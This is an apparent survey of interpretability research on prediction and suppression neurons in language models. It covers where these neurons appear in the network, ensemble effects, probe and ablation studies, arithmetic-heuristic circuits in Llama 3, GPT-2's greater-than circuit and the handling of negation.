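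Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than most other neurons in the layer, so the original method of searching among neurons with large weights can miss them. This weakens a result in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The study selected the ten neurons with the lowest logit variance from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. The two versions of each model shared most of these neurons, with similar weights, and the study concluded that entropy neurons can't explain why further training changes a model's confidence. But the comparison used only weights, not activations, so it couldn't show whether the same neurons fire more or less often after the extra training.

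## Position in the network and neurons that share a token set

Several neurons in GPT-2 medium affect the probability of year tokens, some raising it and others lowering it. Their positions in the network follow a pattern found in many models, but it is much less certain why there are so many of them.

### Counts by depth

Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons in GPT-2 medium become more common after the network's midpoint, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This pattern barely differs between their five training runs of the model. It also largely holds in the Pythia models they tested, which have 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, even though those models were trained on different text and run each layer's attention and feed-forward parts in parallel rather than in sequence.

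In a June 2025 revision, Lad and colleagues extended their count from 11 models to 16, adding models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Prediction neurons again appear around the midpoint of the network. Their density peaks at about 85% of its depth (layer 20 of 24, or layer 27 of 32), after which suppression neurons outnumber them.

The size of the peaks varies far more between models than their position. In Phi, the peak densities are nearly 15% for prediction neurons and 25% for suppression neurons, while in GPT-2 both kinds peak at around 3%. These percentages depend on the kurtosis cutoff, so they are less reliable than the order in which the two kinds appear.

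A high density doesn't show that neurons share token sets. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 25% would be 2,500 suppression neurons. If they all acted on broad categories such as years or pronouns, many would have to share a category. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each could suppress a different word.

The counts also leave out indirect effects. A neuron in layer 6 could make years more likely by activating a year neuron in layer 20. Its own output weights need not point towards years, so it might not be counted as a prediction neuron. The rise after the midpoint therefore shows where neurons start to promote or suppress tokens directly, which may be later than where the model starts to compute that a year is likely to come next.

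### Looped models

In an ordinary model, the last layers are both the furthest from the input and the closest to the output. Looped models run the same layers several times, so a repeated layer acts at several distances from the input and output. Ouro 1.4B runs all 24 of its layers four times in training, so its last layer acts at steps 24, 48, 72 and 96. Huginn-0125 has two layers that run once at the start, four that repeat, and two that run once at the end. With 32 repeats, the four middle layers account for 128 of its 132 steps.

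According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, the numbers of prediction and suppression neurons at each depth in looped models tend to resemble those in ordinary models. If a looped model has final layers that run only once, most of these neurons are in those layers, which suggests that closeness to the output matters more than the number of preceding steps. Ouro has no such layers, so these neurons have to be in the repeated block.

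The study used the logit lens to read Ouro's answers to multiple-choice science questions after every layer. Because of this arrangement, accuracy falls at the start of each later pass, while the early layers undo the nearly finished prediction, and then recovers.

If neurons were counted at each step, Ouro would have four peaks of suppression neurons, but all four would contain the same neurons. The study therefore treats the counts as secondary. Testing whether a year neuron has the same function on the first and last passes requires comparing its activations on each pass and ablating it on one pass at a time.

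### From counts to stages

Lad and colleagues use the counts as part of a larger account, in which a model predicts the next token in four stages. In the first, "detokenization", early layers join word fragments into words and names. In the second, "feature engineering", the layers up to about the midpoint build features of the text. In the third, "prediction ensembling", many neurons together turn those features into candidate next tokens. In the last, "residual sharpening", suppression neurons remove information no longer needed for the prediction. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, presents the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer can belong to several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

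The counts are measurements of weights, whereas "ensembling" and "sharpening" are claims about what the neurons achieve. These claims need evidence of their own.

Part of the evidence for ensembling comes from the logit lens. From about the midpoint of the network, the intermediate predictions move closer to the final one while prediction neurons become more common, which Lad and colleagues suggest is a sign of ensembling. However, the distance to the final prediction has to reach zero at the last layer of any model, whatever its neurons do, so anything that grows through the second half of the network would show the same inverse relationship. For example, the length of the feed-forward layers' output also grows with depth and peaks in the final layers of all 16 models.

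They also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy on the top prediction without retraining, and changes to the middle layers did the least harm. We would expect this if several layers contribute to the same prediction. But they also found that in the second half of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward layers are close to perpendicular, which they interpret as specialisation. Both results can hold, because a layer's output combines thousands of neurons, and a few year neurons in each of two layers would hardly affect the angle between the layers' outputs.

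To test sharpening, the researchers ran blocks of layers twice, so a model might run layers 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7. Repeating a block from the second half lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on some benchmarks. But repeating a block repeats everything in it, including attention heads and prediction neurons. Prediction neurons are also most common at 80% to 90% of the depth, so the extra confidence could come from promoting the leading candidates twice instead of suppressing the others.

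Looped models repeat layers by design. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found no meaningful drop in entropy from one pass to the next, so running late layers a second time does not always sharpen a prediction. This doesn't contradict the result for ordinary models, because training had adapted the looped models to the repetition.

Calling the effect "sharpening" also assumes that suppression neurons lower the less likely candidates and not the most likely one, but skew doesn't show which candidate will be most likely when a neuron fires.

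### Several neurons for years

In one GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues show a group of neurons, some promoting and some suppressing, that all act on year tokens. For each neuron, one plot shows its logit effects on years and on other tokens, and another shows its activations grouped by the true next token. These plots are their evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, their proposal that the neurons' separate errors partly cancel.

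Plots of one neuron at a time can't show whether neurons that share a token set fire at the same positions. Suppose three neurons each fire before a third of all years. They could be an ensemble, all firing before the same third, in which case the model has three estimates for those years and none for the others. Or they could divide the labour, with one firing in citations, another in copyright notices and the third in biographies. Between them they would cover every year, but the model would have only one estimate at each position. Counting how many of the neurons fire at the same position can distinguish the two cases.

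Removing neurons in pairs is another way to tell whether they act at the same positions. For a well-calibrated model, a small change to the logits of a set raises the average loss roughly in proportion to the square of the change. If two year neurons shift the logits equally at the same positions, removing both doubles the change and raises the loss about four times as much as removing one. If they fire at different positions, removing both raises the loss only twice as much. This works best for neurons in the last layer, because later layers can compensate when earlier neurons are removed.

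Gurnee and colleagues also discuss why a model would have near-duplicate neurons at all. They were surprised to find, for example, 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. One neuron with output weights twice as long could seemingly replace two. They consider five explanations:

- **Weight decay.** Training penalises large weights, which may favour spreading work across neurons.
- **Dropout.** Training randomly deletes parts of the signal, which may favour spare copies.
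- **Leftovers.** Some neurons were useful earlier in training and have stayed.
- **Partial overlap.** The neurons fire on the same common feature but differ on rarer ones.
- **Ensembling.** The neurons detect the same feature with separate errors.

The first explanation is weaker than it looks because splitting a neuron in two doesn't necessarily reduce the penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights' lengths. A neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 2 has a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5, while two neurons with all lengths equal to 1 produce the same combined output with a total penalty of 4. But a strong activation grows roughly in proportion to the input weights, so the single neuron can produce about the same output with both lengths equal to $\sqrt{2}$, which also gives a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4.

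Dropout is also an unlikely cause. In these GPT-2 models, it zeroes random entries of a feed-forward layer's combined output, not single neurons, so a duplicate neuron would lose the same entries as the original.

The researchers compared weights and found very few exact duplicates. They count this in favour of partial overlap and ensembling, since exact duplicates would make the same errors and combining them would gain nothing. The evidence is indirect for year neurons, because many of the apparent duplicates are alike in what makes them fire, and two neurons can fire on the same inputs without sharing a token set.

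### What averaging can gain

The value of an ensemble depends on how far its members' errors are independent. If $n$ estimates each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right)$$

With eight independent estimates, the error variance falls to 12.5% of that of a single estimate. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 56%. The table gives the remaining variance for other cases:

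| Estimates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 63% | 93% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 30% | 56% | 91% |
| 32 | 3% | 23% | 52% | 90% |

If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them cannot reduce the variance below half that of a single estimate, so even a thousand neurons would do no better than two independent ones. Averaging whole models has the same limitation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the benefit is generally greater when the models make different errors, and that it may diminish as more models are added.

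Neurons add their effects instead of averaging them, but that changes only the scale, which training can adjust through the output weights. It is doubtful that their errors are independent, because all the neurons in a layer read the same residual stream at a given position. If an earlier attention head wrongly adds a signal that a date is coming, every downstream neuron that promotes years may do so in error. The neurons' errors can differ only to the extent that their input weights respond to different information in the stream.

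The correlation between neurons' errors is better measured by comparing positions where a year is about equally likely, using the probabilities from a larger model with the same vocabulary. A simpler method subtracts each neuron's average activation before years from its activations there, does the same for all other positions, and correlates what remains. This method can mistake correct agreement for shared error, because years are much easier to predict in some places than in others. Two neurons that tracked the probability of a year perfectly would both fire strongly after "born in March" and weakly where a year comes as a surprise.

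Prediction and suppression neurons for the same set can also offset errors they share. Suppose both neurons respond to the word "in", which often comes before a year but also before a place. In the invented example below, one unit of activation in the prediction neuron raises the logits of years as much as one unit in the suppression neuron lowers them.

| Context | Prediction neuron | Suppression neuron | Net push towards years |
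|---|---|---|---|
| "in", with a date expected | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| "in", with a place expected | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The prediction neuron alone hardly separates the two contexts, but the difference between the two neurons separates them well because the suppression neuron removes a false alarm that both share. This is a possible reason for having both kinds of neuron, and it doesn't require their errors to be independent. If it is right, the suppression neuron should fire most where the prediction neuron is wrong, which an investigator can check.

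### Probes for "-ing"

Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on tokens that end in "-ing". They collected 24-token passages, half of them ending in an "-ing" token, and recorded activations at the second-to-last token, where the model predicts the last one. Their examples are from GPT-2 XL. They picked neurons, both prediction and suppression, whose logit effects differed greatly between "-ing" tokens and other tokens.

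They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that make a yes-or-no prediction from a learned weighted sum of activations. They trained one probe on each of 32 neurons and others on groups of the best neurons. They think their findings on prediction and suppression neurons suggest that several pathways contribute to the same output.

A group should do better than a single neuron under almost any hypothesis, because a probe can ignore any input that doesn't help. The size of the improvement is more informative. Suppose that each neuron's activation follows a normal distribution and is on average one standard deviation higher before "-ing". The best linear probe then has the following accuracy:

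| Neurons in the probe | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 8 | 92% | 75% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 76% |

Accuracy that climbs steeply as neurons are added indicates that their errors are fairly independent, while accuracy that levels off after the first few indicates that the neurons are mostly redundant. Neurons differ in accuracy, so the comparison should use the measured accuracy of each one.

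Accuracy on balanced classes can also make the neurons look better than they would be on ordinary text. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time for both classes, and "-ing" comes next at 3% of positions. Out of 10,000 positions, the probe correctly flags 270 and wrongly flags 970, so only 22% of its positive answers are right.

A more basic limitation is that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it or combines the neurons as the probe does. For example, suppression neurons tend to fire before members of the set they suppress, so a probe can learn to treat their high activation as evidence for "-ing", just as it does for promotion neurons. In the model, high activation of a suppression neuron makes "-ing" less likely.

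An investigator can get closer to the model's own calculation by fixing the weights in advance. Each neuron's direct contribution to the "-ing" logits is its activation multiplied by its average logit effect on "-ing" tokens and divided by the normalisation scale. If the sum of these contributions predicts "-ing" better than any single one does, the neurons as the model combines them carry more information than each neuron alone. Ablating the neurons one at a time and together then shows whether the model's prediction depends on them. A second probe on 32 other neurons from the same layers would be a useful control, because many unrelated neurons near the end of the network may reflect the prediction already forming.

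### Ten neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, removed groups of neurons from the 3,072 in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer. He groups 20 of them by how often they fire when neuron 2123 is strongly active. Neuron 2123 is strongly active at 11.3% of positions, mostly where the model's next-token prediction is very uncertain. Five "Core" neurons nearly always fire together at these positions and promote common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Ten "Differentiators" fire more selectively, and Balogh describes them as suppressing wrong candidates and repairing word fragments. Five "Specialists" respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

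He zeroed each group on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. The second column gives each group's share of the output length at the positions where neuron 2123 is strongly active.

| Neurons removed | Share of output length | Perplexity | Change | 95% interval |
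|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.79 | – | – |
| 5 Core | 54% | 31.86 | +0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| 10 Differentiators | 23% | 32.20 | +1.3% | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| 5 Specialists | 4% | 31.69 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All 20 | – | 32.44 | +2.1% | 1.6% to 2.5% |

The ten Differentiators add less than half as much to the stream as the five Core neurons, yet removing them does about six times as much damage, or three times as much per neuron. The size of a neuron's output is therefore a poor guide to its importance. These damage figures are averages. Removing the Core neurons raises perplexity by 2.4% where the model is most uncertain but lowers it by 0.4% where the text is most predictable.

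Removing all 20 neurons together raises perplexity by 0.65, while the increases from removing the three groups separately add up to only 0.38. No later layer can respond to an ablation here, so the extra increase must come from the final normalisation or the softmax. We would expect this if the groups push the prediction in overlapping directions, like a pair of year neurons that fire at the same positions.

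The measurements are evidence that the ten neurons help GPT-2 Small predict text. They are weaker evidence that the neurons do so by suppressing wrong candidates, because perplexity doesn't show which tokens gained or lost probability. The neurons also don't share a single token set, so the measurements can't confirm that an ensemble of neurons acts on any one set.

Another possible explanation for the effect of neuron 2378, one of the ten, is that it lowers a leading candidate's probability whether the candidate is right or wrong, since it is the strongest of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. Balogh calls neurons 2378 and 584 a "suppression pair" because both fire at 89% of the positions where either does. Some of that overlap may be due to chance, since two unrelated neurons that each fired 88% of the time, the highest rate among the ten, would overlap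 by about 79%. Still, two neurons that nearly always fire together are unlikely to have very independent errors. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation scale frozen would show how much of the 1.3% comes from a change in confidence.

The effect of the whole layer also fits poorly with the idea that the end of the network sharpens predictions. Balogh compared the probability of the correct token with and without this feed-forward layer. He grouped positions by how many of seven other neurons were active, which indicates how ordinary the text is. The layer raised the correct token's probability by 19 percentage points when none of the seven were active and lowered it by 2 points when all were. It lowered the probability in every group with five or more active, and these groups contain 89% of positions.

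Balogh calls the layer counterproductive in those places, but caution can be worthwhile even when it lowers the probability of the correct token. Lowering a correct token from 90% to 88% adds about 0.02 to the loss. Raising an unexpected correct token from 1% to 5% reduces the loss by 1.6, about 70 times as much.

These results come from one layer of a 12-layer model. The confidence intervals cover variation between passages, not between models, so they don't show whether another training run would produce a similar group of ten. Balogh predicts that deeper models have the same structure in their final layer but did not test this.

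He also reports that no other layer of GPT-2 Small has such tightly linked neurons, based on an automated survey of all 12 layers. But the survey may have missed similar groups in other layers, because it missed the known group in the last layer. The highest overlap it found there was 0.12, although the Core neurons in that layer reach 0.998. The counts by depth are another reason to look beyond the last layer, since suppression neurons in larger models are common in the last few layers.

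## Tracing the inputs and combining different token sets

A year neuron's output weights don't show what made it fire or which year the model will choose, because both depend on other components. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as adding two numbers. To show that a neuron belongs to a circuit, an investigator has to identify the components that supply its input, explain how its effect combines with those of the other neurons involved, and check that changing the input changes the output as this account predicts. Suppose one attention head activates a year neuron after "born in" and another activates it after "copyright". Removing the first head's output from the neuron's input should make years less likely after "born in" but not after "copyright".

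### Attention heads that activate a neuron

Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product that determines a neuron's activation splits into one part for each earlier component. If head $h$ writes the vector $o_h$ at some position, its contribution to neuron $j$, apart from the normalisation scale, is

$$A_{h,j} = o_h \cdot w^{j}_{\text{in}}$$

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used this score to find heads that activate neurons for a single next token. They ranked neurons by their largest dot product with any token's vector and, in GPT-2 Large, took the top 40 in each of the last five layers.

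They then ran the model on 10,000 texts from The Pile, a large public collection that includes books, code and academic papers, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. To make these easier to interpret, they cut words from the start of each text as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. For example, they cut a news article about a baseball stadium down to "while baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go".

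A head counted as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's. This cutoff is relative, so a few heads will usually count as active even if no head contributes much. The researchers kept the heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's texts, because these might respond to one context and not another. GPT-4 read the texts where a head was active and the texts where it was inactive, then described the difference. For the "as" neuron, one head was active in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For a "number" neuron, one head was active for rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another for identifiers, such as "passport number".

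To test a description, the researchers collected ten new texts that strongly activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict whether the head would be active on each text. The score averages the accuracy of the "active" predictions and the accuracy of the "inactive" predictions. The researchers repeated this with the top 20 neurons in the last three or four layers of four smaller or similar models, and with random late neurons in GPT-2 Large.

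| Model | Parameters | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.575 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.621 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.574 |
| GPT-2 Large, random neurons | 774 million | 0.558 |

The chosen neurons from all five models scored higher than the random neurons, and the differences between the distributions were statistically significant. But only GPT-2 Large had its own random baseline, and its gap was just 0.017. The smaller models' higher scores may therefore have little to do with the choice of neurons.

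A score of 0.5 is also the wrong benchmark for a useless description. The paper calls its two shares the true positive and true negative rates, but it divides by the number of predictions of each kind rather than the number of texts of each kind. If GPT-4 gives the same answer for every text, only one share is defined, and the score equals that share. For a head that is active on seven of the ten texts, answering "active" every time scores 0.7, whereas the average of the actual true positive and true negative rates would be 0.5.

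Some low scores are due to GPT-4's limits rather than the heads'. GPT-4 failed on heads that fire when a phrase is about to repeat, as induction heads do, because each text repeats a different phrase, so the texts share no wording. In one case its suggested explanation was that the active texts had "a more complex context". Some matches in the Pythia models may also be false, because the score as defined includes heads in the neuron's own layer, which in Pythia run in parallel with the neurons and can't affect them.

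Neo and colleagues also zeroed individual heads in the three GPT-2 models. As they had predicted, the neuron's token lost more probability on texts where the head was active than on those where it was not. The effect was statistically significant but small relative to the token's original probability, perhaps because other heads respond to the same contexts or take over when one is missing.

Zeroing an attention head changes the input to the "as" neuron, but it also removes the head's output everywhere else, so the head may have promoted "as" directly or through other neurons. To test the path from the head through the "as" neuron to the token, an investigator could subtract the head's output only from that neuron's input, then measure both the neuron's activation and the probability of "as".

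Inputs are easier to trace in the first layer, where only the token vectors and one set of attention heads come before the neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over much of the preceding text. It approximates their combined output as a weighted sum over the tokens in that text, using a single sample text to set the scale. This gives an estimate of how much any token in the vocabulary would raise or lower a neuron's input. The input to neuron 704, for example, rises with "favour", "Labour" and "centre" and falls with "color", "mom" and "Texas", so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. A late prediction neuron also receives input from all the layers in between, and the same calculation would miss most of it.

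### Three sets that single out one number

Neurons that promote different sets can together select the token that the sets have in common.

Suppose the next token must be a whole number from 0 to 999, and all 1,000 start out equally likely. One neuron promotes the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes the 100 numbers ending in 4, and a third promotes the 333 numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two sets share only 154, 164 and 174, and of these only 164 is also in the third. The table shows the probabilities if each neuron adds 2 or 4 to the logits of its set.

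| Number of sets a number belongs to | How many such numbers | Their total probability, adding 2 | Their total probability, adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (only 164) | 1 | 7% | 52% |
| Two | 43 | 38% | 41% |
| One | 375 | 45% | 7% |
| None | 581 | 10% | 0.2% |

If each set adds 2 to the logits of its numbers, 164 has a probability of only 7%, but it is still the most likely number, with $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability of any number in two sets. A model that always outputs its most likely token would therefore output 164. By contrast, three neurons that all promoted 150 to 180 could not give 164 a probability above 1/31, or about 3%, however strong they were.

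The example also predicts what happens when a neuron is missing. If each neuron adds 4, the results are:

| Neuron removed | Probability of 164 | Numbers tied for first place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1 |
| Remainder of 2 | 18% | 3 |
| Ends in 4 | 6% | 10 |
| 150 to 180 | 2.5% | 33 |

Replacing an input gives a more specific prediction than removing one. If a neuron for 180 to 210 fires instead of the one for 150 to 180, the top answer becomes 194, which is 30 too high but still ends in 4 and leaves a remainder of 2. Producing such an error on purpose is good evidence that the model combines the sets in this way.

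### Arithmetic in Llama 3

The range from 150 to 180 comes from neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that this neuron is highly active on subtractions whose result lies in that range, such as "226 − 68 =", and that its output weights promote the same numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step.

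The researchers first patched the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time from one calculation into another. A few heads affected the answer, and each copied information about one of the numbers or the operator to the final position. Most of the feed-forward layers also affected the answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers focused their search for neurons on the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network.

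In the later feed-forward layers, the researchers patched neurons one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the circuit to work well. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each have their own list of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. The circuit therefore consists of whole attention heads, whole early feed-forward layers and selected neurons in the later ones.

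To test whether these parts are enough, the researchers replaced everything else with its average over arithmetic prompts. They measured the result by faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\text{none}}}{N_{\text{full}} - N_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $N$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, and "none" means that every component has its average output. Before single neurons were selected, the circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. This score is different from accuracy, because $N$ can be high even when the circuit gives the wrong answer. For example, $N$ is 0.96 if the correct answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25. Adding the same amount to every logit also changes $N$, even though it doesn't change the probabilities.

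Nikankin and colleagues call the neurons' rules heuristics. In a direct heuristic, the neuron responds to a pattern in both numbers and promotes suitable results, as neuron 12439 does. In an indirect heuristic, the neuron responds to one of the numbers, and its output weights often carry information for later layers instead of promoting results. Only neurons with direct heuristics fit the definition of a prediction neuron. Even these may be hard to find by kurtosis, because a set such as "even numbers" can be large.

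A program compared the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly with the prompts that fit each pattern on a list. If the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, it labelled the neuron with that pattern as a heuristic. It labelled 91% of the selected neurons. The researchers then used the labels to predict which calculations would fail when they zeroed all the neurons with one heuristic. This lowered accuracy on calculations that fit the heuristic by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and had less effect on other calculations. We would expect a partial loss if neurons with other heuristics still promote the right answer.

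In a more demanding test, they worked out which heuristics should apply to each calculation and zeroed the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. This supports the idea that the neurons combine, because labels assigned in advance predicted which neurons each calculation would need. However, the test measured only whether the answer was wrong, not whether the remaining neurons promoted that wrong answer, as in the three-set example.

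The researchers also compared 50 calculations that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. This is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, because the correct answer can still lose to a wrong one whose logit is raised more. The comparison would be more informative if it measured how much the neurons raised the correct answer's logit relative to that of the answer the model chose.

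### Swapping one digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, predicted the specific wrong answers that their interventions would produce. They looked for groups of feed-forward neurons whose activations depend on the units, tens or hundreds digits of the numbers being added. They then copied one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units group's activations from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit, giving 573.

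The table shows how often the answer to an addition changed to exactly the predicted number, out of 200 pairs of sums without carrying.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

A random change would almost never produce the predicted number, so even the lower rates are good evidence that the groups control separate digits. The rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the best of seven cutoffs for each group.

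The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups, so the experiment swaps large parts of ten consecutive layers rather than a few prediction neurons.

When the copied units digit came from a sum with a carry, the answer mostly took the new digit but not the carry. Copying from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578 tended to give 572 rather than 582. Other components probably handle carrying.

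Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these digit circuits. In a small manual check, they found a neuron in the hundreds group for results from 900 to 999 and one in the units group for even results. In the three-set example, the rule "ends in 4" would fit this account, but "leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3" would not, because the remainder depends on all three digits. A model could also single out 164 without the remainder rule, by using three neurons for a hundreds digit of 1, a tens digit of 6 and a units digit of 4. If each neuron adds 4 to the logits of the tokens in its set, 164 gets a probability of 63%, compared with 52% in that example.

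### The same neurons in words and code

The Llama 3 arithmetic neurons also help with calculations written as word problems or code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they were longer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the shared neurons badly impaired calculation in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

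About four in five of these neurons' labels for symbolic addition describe the result rather than the numbers being added. The result labels take the neurons' output weights into account, so most of them describe neurons that promote a set of answers. A neuron's labels often varied a little between the three formats. They were identical across formats for 54% of the shared neurons in addition, but for only 20% to 25% in the other operations.

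The researchers also found calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But these neurons were already promoting the right answer in the successful run, so copying their activations partly just inserts that answer. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for instance in the heads that bring the numbers to the final position. As a control, they also copied activations from calculations with different numbers, but they checked only whether the model then got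 the original calculation right. Checking whether it switched to the other calculation's answer would have tested the neurons' role more directly.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different task. It found that a combination of simple rules was the best of the explanations it tested for how models compare quantities. It based these rules on the structure of the task and did not examine neurons, so the rules may not correspond to any particular neurons.

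### Years later than a given year

After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. GPT-2 splits less common years such as 1732 into two tokens. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 such sentences. They added up the probability of all later years and subtracted that of all other two-digit years. The result was 81.7% on average, so the model usually favours later years.

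To find the circuit, they fed selected parts of the model the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A layer that normally promotes years after 32 should then promote years after 01, which adds wrong answers. They changed one path at a time. For example, they could change a layer's direct path to the logits without changing its influence on later layers.

The circuit has a handful of attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and feed-forward layers 8 to 11, the last four in the network. The heads attend to the start year and write a vector that points strongly towards its token, here "32". This vector passes the start year on to the feed-forward layers rather than predicting the answer, which must be later than 32. Layers 9 and 10 promote the years after the start year, layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after it, and layer 8 contributes mostly through its effect on the later layers.

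When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%. In the reverse experiment, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favoured years that were too early. The researchers identified the inputs, located the main computation and changed the output as predicted, but they mostly worked with whole heads and whole layers.

The single-neuron analysis focused on layer 10, where most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no direct effect on the task. No single neuron could compute "later than the start year", because its activation only scales a fixed list of logit effects, while the correct set of years changes with the sentence. Several neurons together can do it. The combined logit effects of the ten most important neurons roughly followed the right pattern, and adding more neurons made the cutoff sharper.

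As a simplified example, suppose one neuron promotes 40 to 59 and fires when the start year is below 40, while another promotes 60 to 99 and fires when the start year is below 60. After 1732, both fire and together promote 40 to 99, which misses 33 to 39. After 1745, only the second fires, which misses 46 to 59. Neurons with other ranges can fill these gaps.

The circuit also explains some of GPT-2's mistakes. If a prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to predict the year it started, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 Small still favours later ones. Hanna and colleagues found that the model uses the same circuit for these prompts. Given a list of increasing years, it uses the circuit along with one more feed-forward layer and two more heads.

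How the feed-forward layers use the start year is less clear. When the researchers removed all linearly extractable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They also traced the heads' output to whole feed-forward layers, not to each of the ten neurons in layer 10. A natural next step would be to score the heads against those neurons' input weights, as in the work on the "as" neuron.

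### Promotion and suppression in negation

The token sets so far combine by overlap, but a negated phrase requires excluding a set. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals and then suppress amphibians. It could also form a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable answers, such as mammals. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, call the first method suppression and the second construction.

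Comparing only the right answer with the wrong one can't distinguish them. In this invented example, the model first adds 3 to the logit of every animal, and then either lowers amphibians by 3 or raises mammals by 3:

| Mechanism | "dog" | "frog" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction | +6 | +3 | 0 |

With either mechanism, "dog" ends up about 20 times as likely as "frog" if the two started out equally likely. The mechanisms differ only in how likely they make "dog" and "frog" relative to an unrelated word such as "table".

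The researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts, each pair with one positive and one negated version, and tested six models with around 7 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer to the wrong one on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Adding "not" did shift the logits towards the answer that fits the negated prompt in 97.4% of the pairs, but some late attention layers then promoted the wrong answer again. When the researchers stopped the later attention layers from bringing in information from the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to as much as 67.8%.

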